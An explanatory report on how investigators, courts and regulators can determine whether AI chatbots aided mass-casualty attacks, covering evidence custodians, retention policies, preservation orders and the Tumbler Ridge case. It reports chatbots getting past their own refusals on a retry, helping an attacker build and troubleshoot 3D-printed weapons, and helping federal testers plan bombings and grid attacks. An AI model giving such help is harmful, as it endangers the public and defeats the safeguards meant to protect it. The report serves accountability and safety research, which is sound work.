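# Establishing whether AI helped in an attack when the evidence is held by parties with a stake in the answer

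## Who holds the evidence after an attack, and what each holder stands to gain or lose

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT keep records of what people type and how the software replies. After an attack that kills or injures many people, those records can help establish whether an AI system gave the attacker information, encouragement or practical help. Mother Jones, an American investigative magazine, has reported on ChatGPT use before a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025, and a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. None of these was a biological or chemical attack. Such an attack would involve much the same kinds of record, but it would be technically harder, because making a pathogen or a nerve agent takes skills that few people have, whereas a shooter needs little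 instruction.

Anyone who claims that AI did or did not help in an attack usually depends on evidence that someone else controls. The company that runs the AI service (the provider) has the conversations and its own internal records. Police and prosecutors have the attacker's devices and belongings. Each is an interested custodian, meaning that it holds evidence, decides who sees it, and gains or loses by what people take it to show. Outsiders have little to check the custodians' claims against, because the public cannot see chatbot conversations as it can see social media posts. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from their own investigations.

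### Four questions inside "did AI help?"

The claim that AI helped in an attack runs together four questions, which need different evidence:

- Did the attacker use an AI system?
- What did the system tell the attacker?
- Did the attacker act on it?
- Would the attacker have managed without it?

People often take evidence on one of these as evidence on another, or on something it does not address. Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026) reported in November that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got four leading chatbots to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This is good evidence that a chatbot could help an attacker, but it has no bearing on whether one did in any particular case.

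The attacker's use of AI is the easiest thing to establish, though a search of only the first account found can miss most of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned one account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker and found her second account only after the shooting.

An examiner needs whole conversations to learn what the system told the attacker. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes how the chatbot refused to answer a question about a gun accessory, citing safety, and then answered when the user tried again. Someone who saw only the refusal would conclude that the safeguards had worked.

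Establishing whether the attacker acted on the replies takes physical evidence. The same article describes a photograph, uploaded to ChatGPT, of an ammunition magazine that the attacker had already printed. Weeks later she reported a fault in it and received a diagnosis. The photograph ties the conversation to a real object, but only the object or a record of buying parts could show whether she followed the advice. Sometimes the physical evidence is missing altogether. A lawsuit described in Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* alleges that a woman got detailed help from ChatGPT with a plan to poison her husband, and it includes screenshots of the chats. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder, then dropped the case for insufficient evidence.

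The last question is how much more an attacker could do with the AI system than with the other sources they had, which is often called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the term usually means a change in human capability attributable to AI access, but avoids it as a main label because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Nobody can observe the same attacker trying again without the AI system, so no record shows uplift directly, and researchers can only compare groups. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), some participants attempted a complex laboratory procedure with ChatGPT and the internet, and others with the internet alone.

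Suppose such a trial finds that 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 15% succeed when they also have the AI system, an uplift of 5 percentage points. Of the people who succeeded with AI, at least a third (5 out of 15) would have failed without it. The trial cannot show which ones, and it supports a conclusion about a real attacker only if the attacker resembled the participants.

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting from AI but are still limited by their lack of expertise and by the physical work, whereas organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into a working operation. Investigators therefore need to know about the attacker's training, equipment, earlier failures and other helpers. In the Tumbler Ridge case, US prosecutors allege that another person gave the attacker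 advice and money over six months, which that person denies. If the allegation is true, investigators should compare what she could do with the chatbot to what she could do with the internet and a human adviser.

### The records and their limits

A chat log is the stored record of a user's messages and the AI system's replies. An account record holds data about the user and the account. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists names, dates of birth, payment details, internet addresses, device identifiers, approximate locations and times of use. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI counts requests for "content", such as chats, separately from requests for "non-content", such as names and payments. Governments ask for non-content data far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 620 non-content requests and 146 content requests for the first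 half of 2026.

Safety-filter data consists of the scores, flags, thresholds, notes and decisions that the provider's automated checks and human reviewers recorded about a conversation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of checking. Fast classifiers screen messages and replies as they pass, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that both missed. Human operators then sort the alerts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven, so the scores can outlast the conversations.

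| Record | Usual holder | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Provider; sometimes a copy on a device | Requests, replies, refusals, repeated attempts | Whether the user meant it, acted on it or needed it |
| Account records | Provider | Which accounts, devices and payments belong together; times of use | Who was at the keyboard; what the conversations contained |
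| Safety-filter data | Provider | What the provider's systems and reviewers noticed, and when | Anything the filters missed; whether a warning to police would have prevented the attack |
| Staff deliberations | Provider | Who knew of a concern, what they proposed and why managers decided as they did | What the attacker did with the replies |
| Exact model version and settings | Provider | Which system produced the replies; whether a later test is a fair reconstruction | Whether the attacker relied on the replies |
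| Phones and computers | Police and prosecutors | Searches, downloads, messages to other people, traces of chatbot use | Use on devices that police never found |
| Purchases | Police and prosecutors; shops and banks | That the attacker obtained materials, and whether before or after a given reply | Where the idea came from |
| Laboratory traces | Police and prosecutors; forensic laboratories | What the attacker made, by what method and how well | Whether the method came from a chatbot, a book or a colleague |

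The model version is easy to overlook because providers change their systems without changing the product's name. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI update of 25 April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. A journalist or expert who types an attacker's question into today's chatbot may be testing a different system from the one the attacker used. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the exact version, its standing instructions, the settings that control randomness in its replies, and a log of changes. Even an examiner with full access to the model's internals gets only indicators, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cautions against treating them as automatic proof of cause.

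The two main custodians, the police and the provider, may hold some of the same evidence. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) uses standard forensic tools to examine cached files, chat logs and metadata that the application leaves on a computer. A mismatch between the police's copy and the provider's would be informative, but comparing them depends on the chain of custody, the documented history of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it.

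### What each party wants the answer to be

OpenAI has the most visible stake at present. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in September that 30 of those suits were new ones over Tumbler Ridge. Florida opened a criminal investigation in April and has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, a statement from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that they concealed risks and suppressed internal warnings. The state then asked a judge to temporarily stop the company from developing new models, as Kveglis reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026). Such an order could cost a provider more than any single award of damages, and stricter regulation and nervous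 investors could add to the losses.

Providers can also gain good publicity from detecting a suspect's account. After the Florida shooting, OpenAI emphasised that it had identified the suspect's account and "proactively shared" it with law enforcement, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. A safety flag raised after an attack suggests diligence, but one raised eight months before, as at Tumbler Ridge, suggests that the company had notice and did not call the police.

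Police want to explain a crime and, if the attacker is alive, to see a conviction. Chat logs help with both, but they can also draw attention away from warnings that the police missed. Officers had confiscated guns from the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home and later returned them, though authorities say those were not the guns used in the attack. A story centred on the provider's silence would be convenient for the police, but none of this shows that they have slanted anything.

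Elected prosecutors answer to voters as well as to courts. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), quoted Uthmeier as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". He held the post by appointment at the time and later won a full term, according to CBS News' *James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general race, defeating Jose Javier Rodriguez*. Governments can also be litigants. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for negligence over a shooting, so a finding against the company would help the province's claim. It might also ease the pressure on public services, since one Canadian commentator blamed the shooting partly on mental-health services and law enforcement.

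Plaintiffs need the logs to show that the chatbot contributed to their loss. A criminal defendant can gain from blaming the chatbot or from arguing that the chats mean little. The lawyer for a man accused of starting a fire in Los Angeles made the second argument, telling Levenson in *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* that the logs were "neither a confession nor a crime scene". The press has an interest in striking stories and occasionally a more direct stake. Mother Jones, which has published much of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge chats, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

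### How a stake distorts evidence without forgery

A holder of evidence with a stake in the answer seldom needs to fake a record, because it can simply not look. A provider that has not searched can truthfully say it found nothing. One AI industry source told Mother Jones that accounts sold to businesses are often "a total blind spot", because AI companies sell them with a promise to examine conversations only in exceptional circumstances. Looking also carries a risk, since staff who write down a concern may later have to explain why nobody acted on it. Investigators can also fail to request relevant evidence. The subpoena list that Florida published in April 2026 covers OpenAI's policies, organisation charts, staff and public statements, but not the model version or the safety-filter data for the suspect's account. An inquiry body, meaning a commission, inquest or agency that establishes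 what happened without deciding guilt or damages, can pursue questions that neither side in a lawsuit has reason to ask.

Evidence can also be lost without bad intent when a company deletes records on a routine schedule. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to remove chats within 30 days after a user deletes them, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons, so relevant chats could be gone before anyone knows they matter. A preservation order legally bars the holder from deleting specified records, but it does not by itself let anyone read them.

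In selective disclosure, a holder releases true records that favour it and withholds others. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI announced that it had found the second account and given it to the authorities. It published nothing about the account's contents, which the public learned of from journalists months later. The company may have had good reasons for its silence, but it disclosed the part that reflected well on it. Police can do the same by releasing a suspect's worst messages without the AI's refusals around them. The safeguard is independent access to the original records by an examiner whom neither the provider nor the prosecution chose or pays.

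Evidence holders can shape the answer through framing even when no records are missing. After the Las Vegas explosion, the sheriff called the use of generative AI a "game changer", while OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings. Both statements could be true, because the sheriff was talking about use and the company was arguing about uplift. The public availability of the information does not settle the question of uplift, because a chatbot can still save a novice the work of finding, selecting and understanding it. Adversarial review, in which experts for sides that want different answers test a finding against the same material, is designed to expose this kind of confusion between use and uplift.

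### Good reasons to withhold

Those who hold the evidence can have good reasons to keep it secret. People tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, and a log may expose relatives and friends who did nothing wrong. Publicity before a trial can prejudice a jury. Jack Campbell, the local prosecutor in the Florida State University case, acknowledged the ChatGPT evidence but declined to discuss it outside the courtroom. Providers have trade secrets in their code and system documentation, and a full description of the safety filters would help people evade them. Some chatbot replies contain instructions that another attacker could use.

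Custodians can also invoke these reasons on behalf of people who have not raised them. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI asked the court to seal filed documents, keeping them from the public, and cited provincial privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US statute on electronic communications. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge rejected all three reasons on 3 December, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed narrow redactions of weapons instructions, and of some names for safety reasons, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

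Most of these reasons justify keeping material from the public, but not necessarily from an examiner bound by confidentiality. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents could work with sensitive systems on the provider's premises. The distinction between the public and examiners would matter more after a biological or chemical attack than after a shooting, because the replies that best showed uplift would also be the most dangerous to publish.

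## Preserving the records before they are deleted

Arguments about who may read the records matter only while the records exist, and which records are kept in the first few weeks after an attack can determine what anyone can later prove.

### What disappears, and when

Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats stay until the user deletes them or, in a business account, until the employer's retention policy removes them. Once a user deletes a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days, and its support staff cannot restore it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same limit for deleted Claude chats. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats with its Gemini assistant are deleted automatically after 18 months by default, and temporary chats last 72 hours.

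| Record | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No single period stated |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in business accounts, unless flagged | 72 hours |
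| Business workspaces | The customer's administrator decides; deleted chats go within 30 days | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Separate terms |
| Developers' connections (the API) | 30 days, or nothing under a zero-retention agreement | 30 days, or less by agreement for most models | Separate terms |
| Flagged chats and banned accounts | Longer, with no period stated | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years if a human reviewed the chat |
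| Safety-filter scores | No period stated | Up to 7 years | No period stated |

A safety flag can extend how long a chat is kept, even if its author tried to delete it. For Claude, the extension is long and definite. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* allows the company to keep banned accounts and content for longer but doesn't specify how long, so an investigator can't work out a deadline from it and should assume 30 days.

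Some copies of a chat remain after the chat is deleted, but without the user's name. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, and Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user has agreed to their use in training. A search by account name would miss these copies, but an examiner who had a distinctive phrase from the attacker's phone might find one by searching for that phrase.

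The AI company may not have the chats from a business account. According to Slack's listing for OpenAI's app, the customer's administrators choose the retention period for business workspaces, which must be at least 90 days. Under a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI keeps neither the prompts nor the replies. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new safety system that looks for misuse across many requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI would receive only the category and severity of an alert. It is also developing a version in which it stores the content encrypted and only the customer has the keys. If an attacker used an employer's or university's account of this kind, a preservation order served on OpenAI would save very little. The order would have to go to the customer and cover the keys as well as the files.

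Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required data from its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, even for most customers that had zero-retention agreements, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. When customers use those models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google, so investigators would need to approach that company for it.

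Retention policies also change. Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*, an older policy, set a retention period of ten years for data attached to user feedback, while the current policy sets five. Investigators need the version in force when the attacker was using the service.

### What to freeze first

Under a rule in digital forensics called the order of volatility, investigators first collect whatever will vanish soonest, even if something more durable would be more valuable. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* adapts the rule to AI systems by ranking evidence in nine layers. The most fleeting is the working memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. The next three are the full text assembled for the model (the user's message together with hidden instructions and retrieved documents), data in transit, and the memory of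 the host computers. Stored logs come next, then searchable document collections and the saved memories of AI agents. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the training data last longest.

By the time anyone investigates an attack, the top four layers have almost certainly gone, unless the provider was already recording them. The practical order therefore starts with the logs, and for a chatbot it would look something like this:

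1. Temporary chats, recently deleted chats and short-lived files. Some files in ChatGPT's enterprise workspaces can expire after 48 hours.
2. Logs of requests made through a developer's connection, which last about 30 days.
3. Saved memories, custom instructions and account settings. These have no expiry date, but anyone with the attacker's password can change them.
4. The provider's own settings, such as the hidden instructions, filter thresholds and model version, which the next software update may replace.
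5. Flagged chats, filter scores and payment records, which usually last months or years.

The third and fourth items are easy to neglect because they have no deletion deadline. Freezing the account protects the third by preventing anyone from logging in and altering it.

### Legal tools for stopping deletion

No single instrument covers every record and every custodian. The fastest ones belong to the police.

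| Tool | Who can use it | How fast | For how long | Does it plainly cover a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preservation request, 18 U.S.C. 2703(f) | US federal, state and local government bodies | Same day, without a judge | 90 days, plus 90 on renewal | Disputed |
| Canadian preservation demand | Police and other public officers | Same day, without a judge | 21 days, or 90 for a foreign offence | Yes, as computer data; reach abroad is uncertain |
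| Canadian preservation order | The same officers, through a judge or justice | As fast as a court will hear them | 90 days | Yes, with the same doubt about reach |
| Budapest Convention request | Governments that have joined the treaty | Potentially hours, through round-the-clock contact points | At least 60 days | Yes, as stored computer data, but through national law |
| US litigation hold | Anyone with a likely civil claim | The duty starts once a lawsuit is foreseeable | Until the case ends | Yes, if the provider is or will be a party |
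| EU AI Act log retention | Nobody needs to ask | Continuous, once the duty applies | At least six months | Usually not |

An American police officer can begin by sending a letter under Section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, which requires a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve the records and other evidence it already has while the government seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider does not have to keep future messages. Congress wrote the Act in 1986 with email and data storage in mind, and whether it covers ChatGPT is now a question for the courts. It is also unclear how far such a letter applies to staff messages, since the Act is mainly about customers' communications and accounts, but sending one takes little effort.

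Canada's preservation powers, in force since 2015, cover computer data generally, so police don't have to settle what kind of service a chatbot is before using them. An officer who reasonably suspects an offence can demand preservation immediately, but in a domestic case the demand lasts only 21 days and cannot be repeated for the same data. When it expires, the holder must destroy any data it would not otherwise have kept, unless a court order now requires the data to be kept. Officers also cannot serve a demand on a person under investigation for the offence, which could matter if police come to suspect the provider itself.

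Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that both Canada and the United States have joined, Canadian police can ask American authorities to preserve records in California while the police prepare a formal request for the contents. The treaty binds governments, so the American authorities would still have to use their own law to make the company preserve the records, and the dispute about whether section 2703(f) covers chatbots could arise again.

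Victims' families cannot use any of these powers, but in the United States they can rely on the duty to preserve evidence for litigation. Once a party knows, or should know, that evidence may be relevant to a future lawsuit, it must suspend routine deletion. A letter from the families' lawyer makes it hard for a provider to deny that it knew. The duty also covers staff deliberations and filter settings, which police investigating the attacker may have no reason to request. However, nobody checks compliance until something is missing. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can then order measures to cure the harm if a party failed to take reasonable steps, the data cannot be replaced and the loss hurt the other side. The harshest measures, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the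 data. The rule also does little about a company that has the records but is unlikely to be sued, such as a cloud host.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, whether or not anyone asks them to. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. "High-risk" refers mainly to listed uses, such as hiring or border control, and to safety components of products, so a general chatbot that someone misuses to plan an attack would normally fall outside the definition. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the Act also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering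 the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

### The New York Times preservation order

The best-documented dispute over preserving chatbot records arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied the newspaper's articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. Any reproduction would appear in the chat logs. In January 2024 the newspaper wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve the logs, but OpenAI continued to remove chats that users had deleted.

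A year later the newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs asked for a court order. OpenAI said it could not keep only the conversations that mentioned the plaintiffs' work. At a hearing on 22 January 2025, according to Law360's *OpenAI*, the court refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The plaintiffs asked again in May, and on 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on.

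Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider her preservation order. It argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that keeping everything was out of proportion to the case. In her *Order* of 16 May, Wang (2025) doubted that the deleted chats resembled the rest. She imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and then asked for the chats to be deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The inference is stronger for someone planning a killing, because they have far more to hide.

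The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers' API access. It exempted enterprise and education customers and anyone with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the order an overreach that broke the company's privacy promises to users, and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored chats. The objection had substance, because almost none of the people affected had any connection with the lawsuit, and a stored chat can leak or attract another legal demand even if the first plaintiff never reads it. Some users were angry to learn that their deleted chats had been kept, and VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes the software engineer Simon Willison suggesting that paying customers might switch providers.

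OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. It still had to store some data from April to September 2025, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The stored data starts a month before the order of 13 May, which fits the 30-day delay before OpenAI erases chats that users delete. Chats deleted in mid-April still existed on 13 May, but most of those deleted in the first year of the lawsuit were gone.

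The parties then disputed whether OpenAI had obeyed. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs and put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the publisher of Mother Jones, filed a motion for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also say it considered how to comply with the May order, decided it would be hard and did nothing. About 5% of a sample of 20 million chats chosen as evidence had disappeared before OpenAI could hand the sample over.

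They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on that sample, find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, tell the jury so, and award them costs. They rely partly on Rule 37(e) and partly on Rule 37(b), which lets courts punish parties for disobeying a court order. They argue that Rule 37(b) can apply even to negligence. If they are right, a specific order protects the injured side much better than a general duty to preserve, because that side need not prove what the company intended.

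Moreno (2026) reported on 14 August that OpenAI denies breaking the order or misrepresenting its ability to search its data. According to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026), OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs want an "end run around proving their case" and that it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the work. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026) adds that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine for hard-fought litigation.

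In 2025, OpenAI told the court that it was taking the steps it could and told the public that it was storing the chats separately. The allegation that it took no steps is hard to reconcile with those statements, so either the plaintiffs have overstated the testimony or OpenAI's assurances were incomplete. It also matters when the missing 5% disappeared, because the duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025. The motion is one side's account, and much of the testimony is blacked out. But Wang herself, at a hearing in February 2026, described compliance with her May order as an ongoing issue, given how explicit the order had been.

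The order was broad largely because OpenAI said it could not separate relevant chats from irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs now say OpenAI had already built and used tools for searching large sets of chats. A court that accepts a provider's account of its own technical limits may order it to keep too much or too little, and an independent engineer could test such claims early. After an attack, finding the relevant chats should be much easier because investigators usually know whose chats they want. An order covering one person's accounts takes little work to obey and doesn't affect other users' deleted chats, so the main privacy objection in the copyright case would mostly not apply.

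### What a good order names

An order that asks only for "chats" will miss most of what an examiner needs to establish what the system did and what the provider knew. *AI Forensics* calls for a verifiable, timestamped link between a reply and the exact system that produced it, and Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have the organisation's decisions as well as its technical logs. A full order would name:

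- every account that the provider can link to the attacker by device, phone number, payment card or internet address, including banned accounts and any that come to light later;
- complete conversations, including deleted and temporary ones, with all uploaded and generated files. ChatGPT can save a file separately, so it may survive after the user deletes the chat;
- saved memories, custom instructions and connected services. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* confirms that even a temporary chat can draw on these if the user allows it;
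- safety flags and scores, the thresholds in force on each date, and any automatic action that followed;
- human reviewers' notes, and the record of who opened the conversations. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log of such access for its most capable models;
- staff messages about the account, the routes for escalating a concern, and the decisions that managers took;
- the model version, the hidden system instructions and the other settings behind each reply, with a copy of the model itself if the provider plans to retire it;
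- deletion records and the retention policy in force at the time. OpenAI keeps an audit record when someone asks it to erase personal data, which could show that material once existed;
- an explanation of what the fields in the logs mean. OpenAI told the News Plaintiffs that it had no documentation explaining all of them, so an order may need to require staff to write one.

The order should also require the provider to keep the data in searchable form and to record a digital fingerprint of each file, so that later changes can be detected. Wang's order came in May 2025, but the testimony about compliance that the plaintiffs now rely on came in April 2026. A sworn statement within a few days of the order, describing what the provider had preserved and what was already gone, would have exposed a problem while there was still time to fix it.

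### An invented example

In this invented example, an attack takes place on 1 June. The attacker had two accounts with a chatbot provider that purges chats exactly 30 days after the user deletes them.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 20 May | The attacker deletes the chats in the first account |
| −2 | 30 May | The attacker deletes the chats in the second account |
| 0 | 1 June | The attack |
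| 18 | 19 June | The provider purges the first account's deleted chats |
| 28 | 29 June | The provider purges the second account's deleted chats |
| 33 | 4 July | Police discover the second account |

The first account's chats are due to be deleted on day 18, so a preservation request from the police on day 5 would save them, but one on day 20 would be too late.

Whether the second account's chats survive depends on the wording of the day-5 letter. If the letter names only the email address that police found on the attacker's phone, the provider has no instruction to look for other accounts, and the second set of chats is deleted five days before anyone knows of it. If the letter covers every account that the provider can link to the same person, and a shared payment card reveals the second account on day 10, both sets survive.

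How long a provider must keep the records also depends on the type of request. An American request made on day 5 lasts until day 95. A Canadian demand made the same day expires on day 26. Unless police have obtained a court order by then, the provider must destroy the deleted chats it was keeping only because of the demand.

If the second account's chats have been deleted, investigators may still find its sign-up details, payments and times of use, along with any conversations that the provider had flagged and kept. The attacker's computer may contain fragments of the other conversations. With this evidence, investigators could show that the attacker used the second account in the days before the attack, but perhaps not what the chatbot told the attacker.

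## Obtaining the records from an AI provider

A provider still holds the records it has preserved, and anyone else who wants to read them needs a legal way to get them. The fastest legal processes give the records to the police, and the public is usually the last to see them.

| Route | Who can use it | Rough speed | Who reads the records | Who usually does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The provider, on its own initiative | Hours or days | Whoever the provider chooses, normally police | Families, regulators, the press |
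| Emergency disclosure | Police, if the provider agrees | Hours or days | Police | Everyone else |
| Subpoena, warrant or production order | Police and prosecutors | Days or weeks | Investigators, and the defence if there is a trial | Families, the press |
| Cross-border request | Police, through their government | Months | Police in the country that asked | Families, the press |
| Regulator's order | Privacy commissioners and similar bodies | Months, or longer if the company goes to court | The regulator's staff | Families; the public gets only a report |
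| Civil discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Months or years | The other side's lawyers and experts | The public, and sometimes the lawyers' own clients |
| Unsealing of court files | Anyone, including journalists | Months after a party files the records | Everyone | Nobody, apart from redacted passages |

### How police obtain chats

The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 US law under which police send preservation letters, also limits what a provider may hand over. A provider covered by the Act generally cannot disclose the contents of a customer's messages without the customer's consent or a warrant. The exception that matters most after an attack is for emergencies. A provider may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. Disclosure under this exception is voluntary, so a request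 succeeds only if the provider is convinced of the danger.

After a shooting, the emergency can end quickly. In the first hours at Tumbler Ridge, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) thought there might be two attackers because officers had heard different names, according to CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). A second attacker at large would have been a strong reason for an urgent request. School camera footage then showed that there was only one attacker, who was dead. After a biological or chemical attack, the emergency could last for weeks, since police would need to know whether the attacker had made more of the agent and hospitals would need to know what it was.

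Once the danger has passed, American investigators need formal legal process. A subpoena gets them a customer's name, payment details and connection times. They need a court order for most other account records, and a search warrant based on probable cause for the chats. In Canada, police ask a judge for a production order, which compels a company to hand over specified documents or data.

Police outside the United States have a further problem, because the largest AI providers are American. Traditionally, they get records through a treaty request. The Canadian government, for example, asks the US Department of Justice for help, and American lawyers apply to an American judge. This commonly takes months. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their police send orders directly to American companies, and Canada opened negotiations on one in 2022. Canadian police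 can also apply to their own courts. In 2018 British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that a judge could issue a production order against Craigslist, an American company with no physical presence in the province. Enforcing such an order against an unwilling company is harder, particularly if the company believes American law forbids it to comply.

None of these routes gives the records to anyone outside law enforcement unless there is a trial, when the prosecution must normally share its evidence with the defence. Defence lawyers have a strong reason to look for gaps in the logs. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself, so she will have no defence lawyer to check them.

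### How everyone else obtains them

A regulator can order a company to produce records without suing it, and its staff can read them in confidence. How much this adds depends on whether the regulator sees original records. In an earlier inquiry into ChatGPT, Canadian privacy regulators used long written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with its employees, published studies and their own tests of the chatbot, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Only the tests and the studies by outside experts were independent of what OpenAI chose to tell the regulators or publish. The inquiry was also slow, running from May 2023 to May 2026, according to the *Newsroom* page of British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC).

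In civil discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. The copyright case against OpenAI produced the fullest argument so far about who should select the chats to hand over. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news publishers asked for 120 million logs, OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

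OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Wang thought even conversations containing no copied articles could help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Similarly, after an attack, chats that never mention a weapon may show how much chemistry the attacker already knew, or how readily the system usually answered their questions. Both are relevant to uplift. A keyword search by the provider would miss these chats.

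The privacy safeguards in the copyright case would be harder to apply after an attack. Stein relied on the reduced size of the sample, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with the documents they receive. Removing the user's name after an attack would defeat the purpose of obtaining the records, so privacy would depend mostly on restricting who can read them. The logs in the copyright case were for "attorneys' eyes only". Under such a restriction, a bereaved family's lawyers might obtain the chats but be unable to show them to the family.

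The public sees discovery documents only if one of the parties files them in court and the judge declines to seal them. American courts presume that people may read what litigants file, but that presumption does not cover the much larger body of material that the parties exchange and never file. Unsealing can therefore result in selective disclosure, because the side that filed the documents chose which ones to file.

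### The Tumbler Ridge records

The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge records has involved nearly all of these routes. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

| Date | What happened | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flags the attacker's account. Staff review it, and OpenAI bans it without telling police | Only OpenAI knows |
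| After the ban | The attacker opens a second account | OpenAI does not connect it to her |
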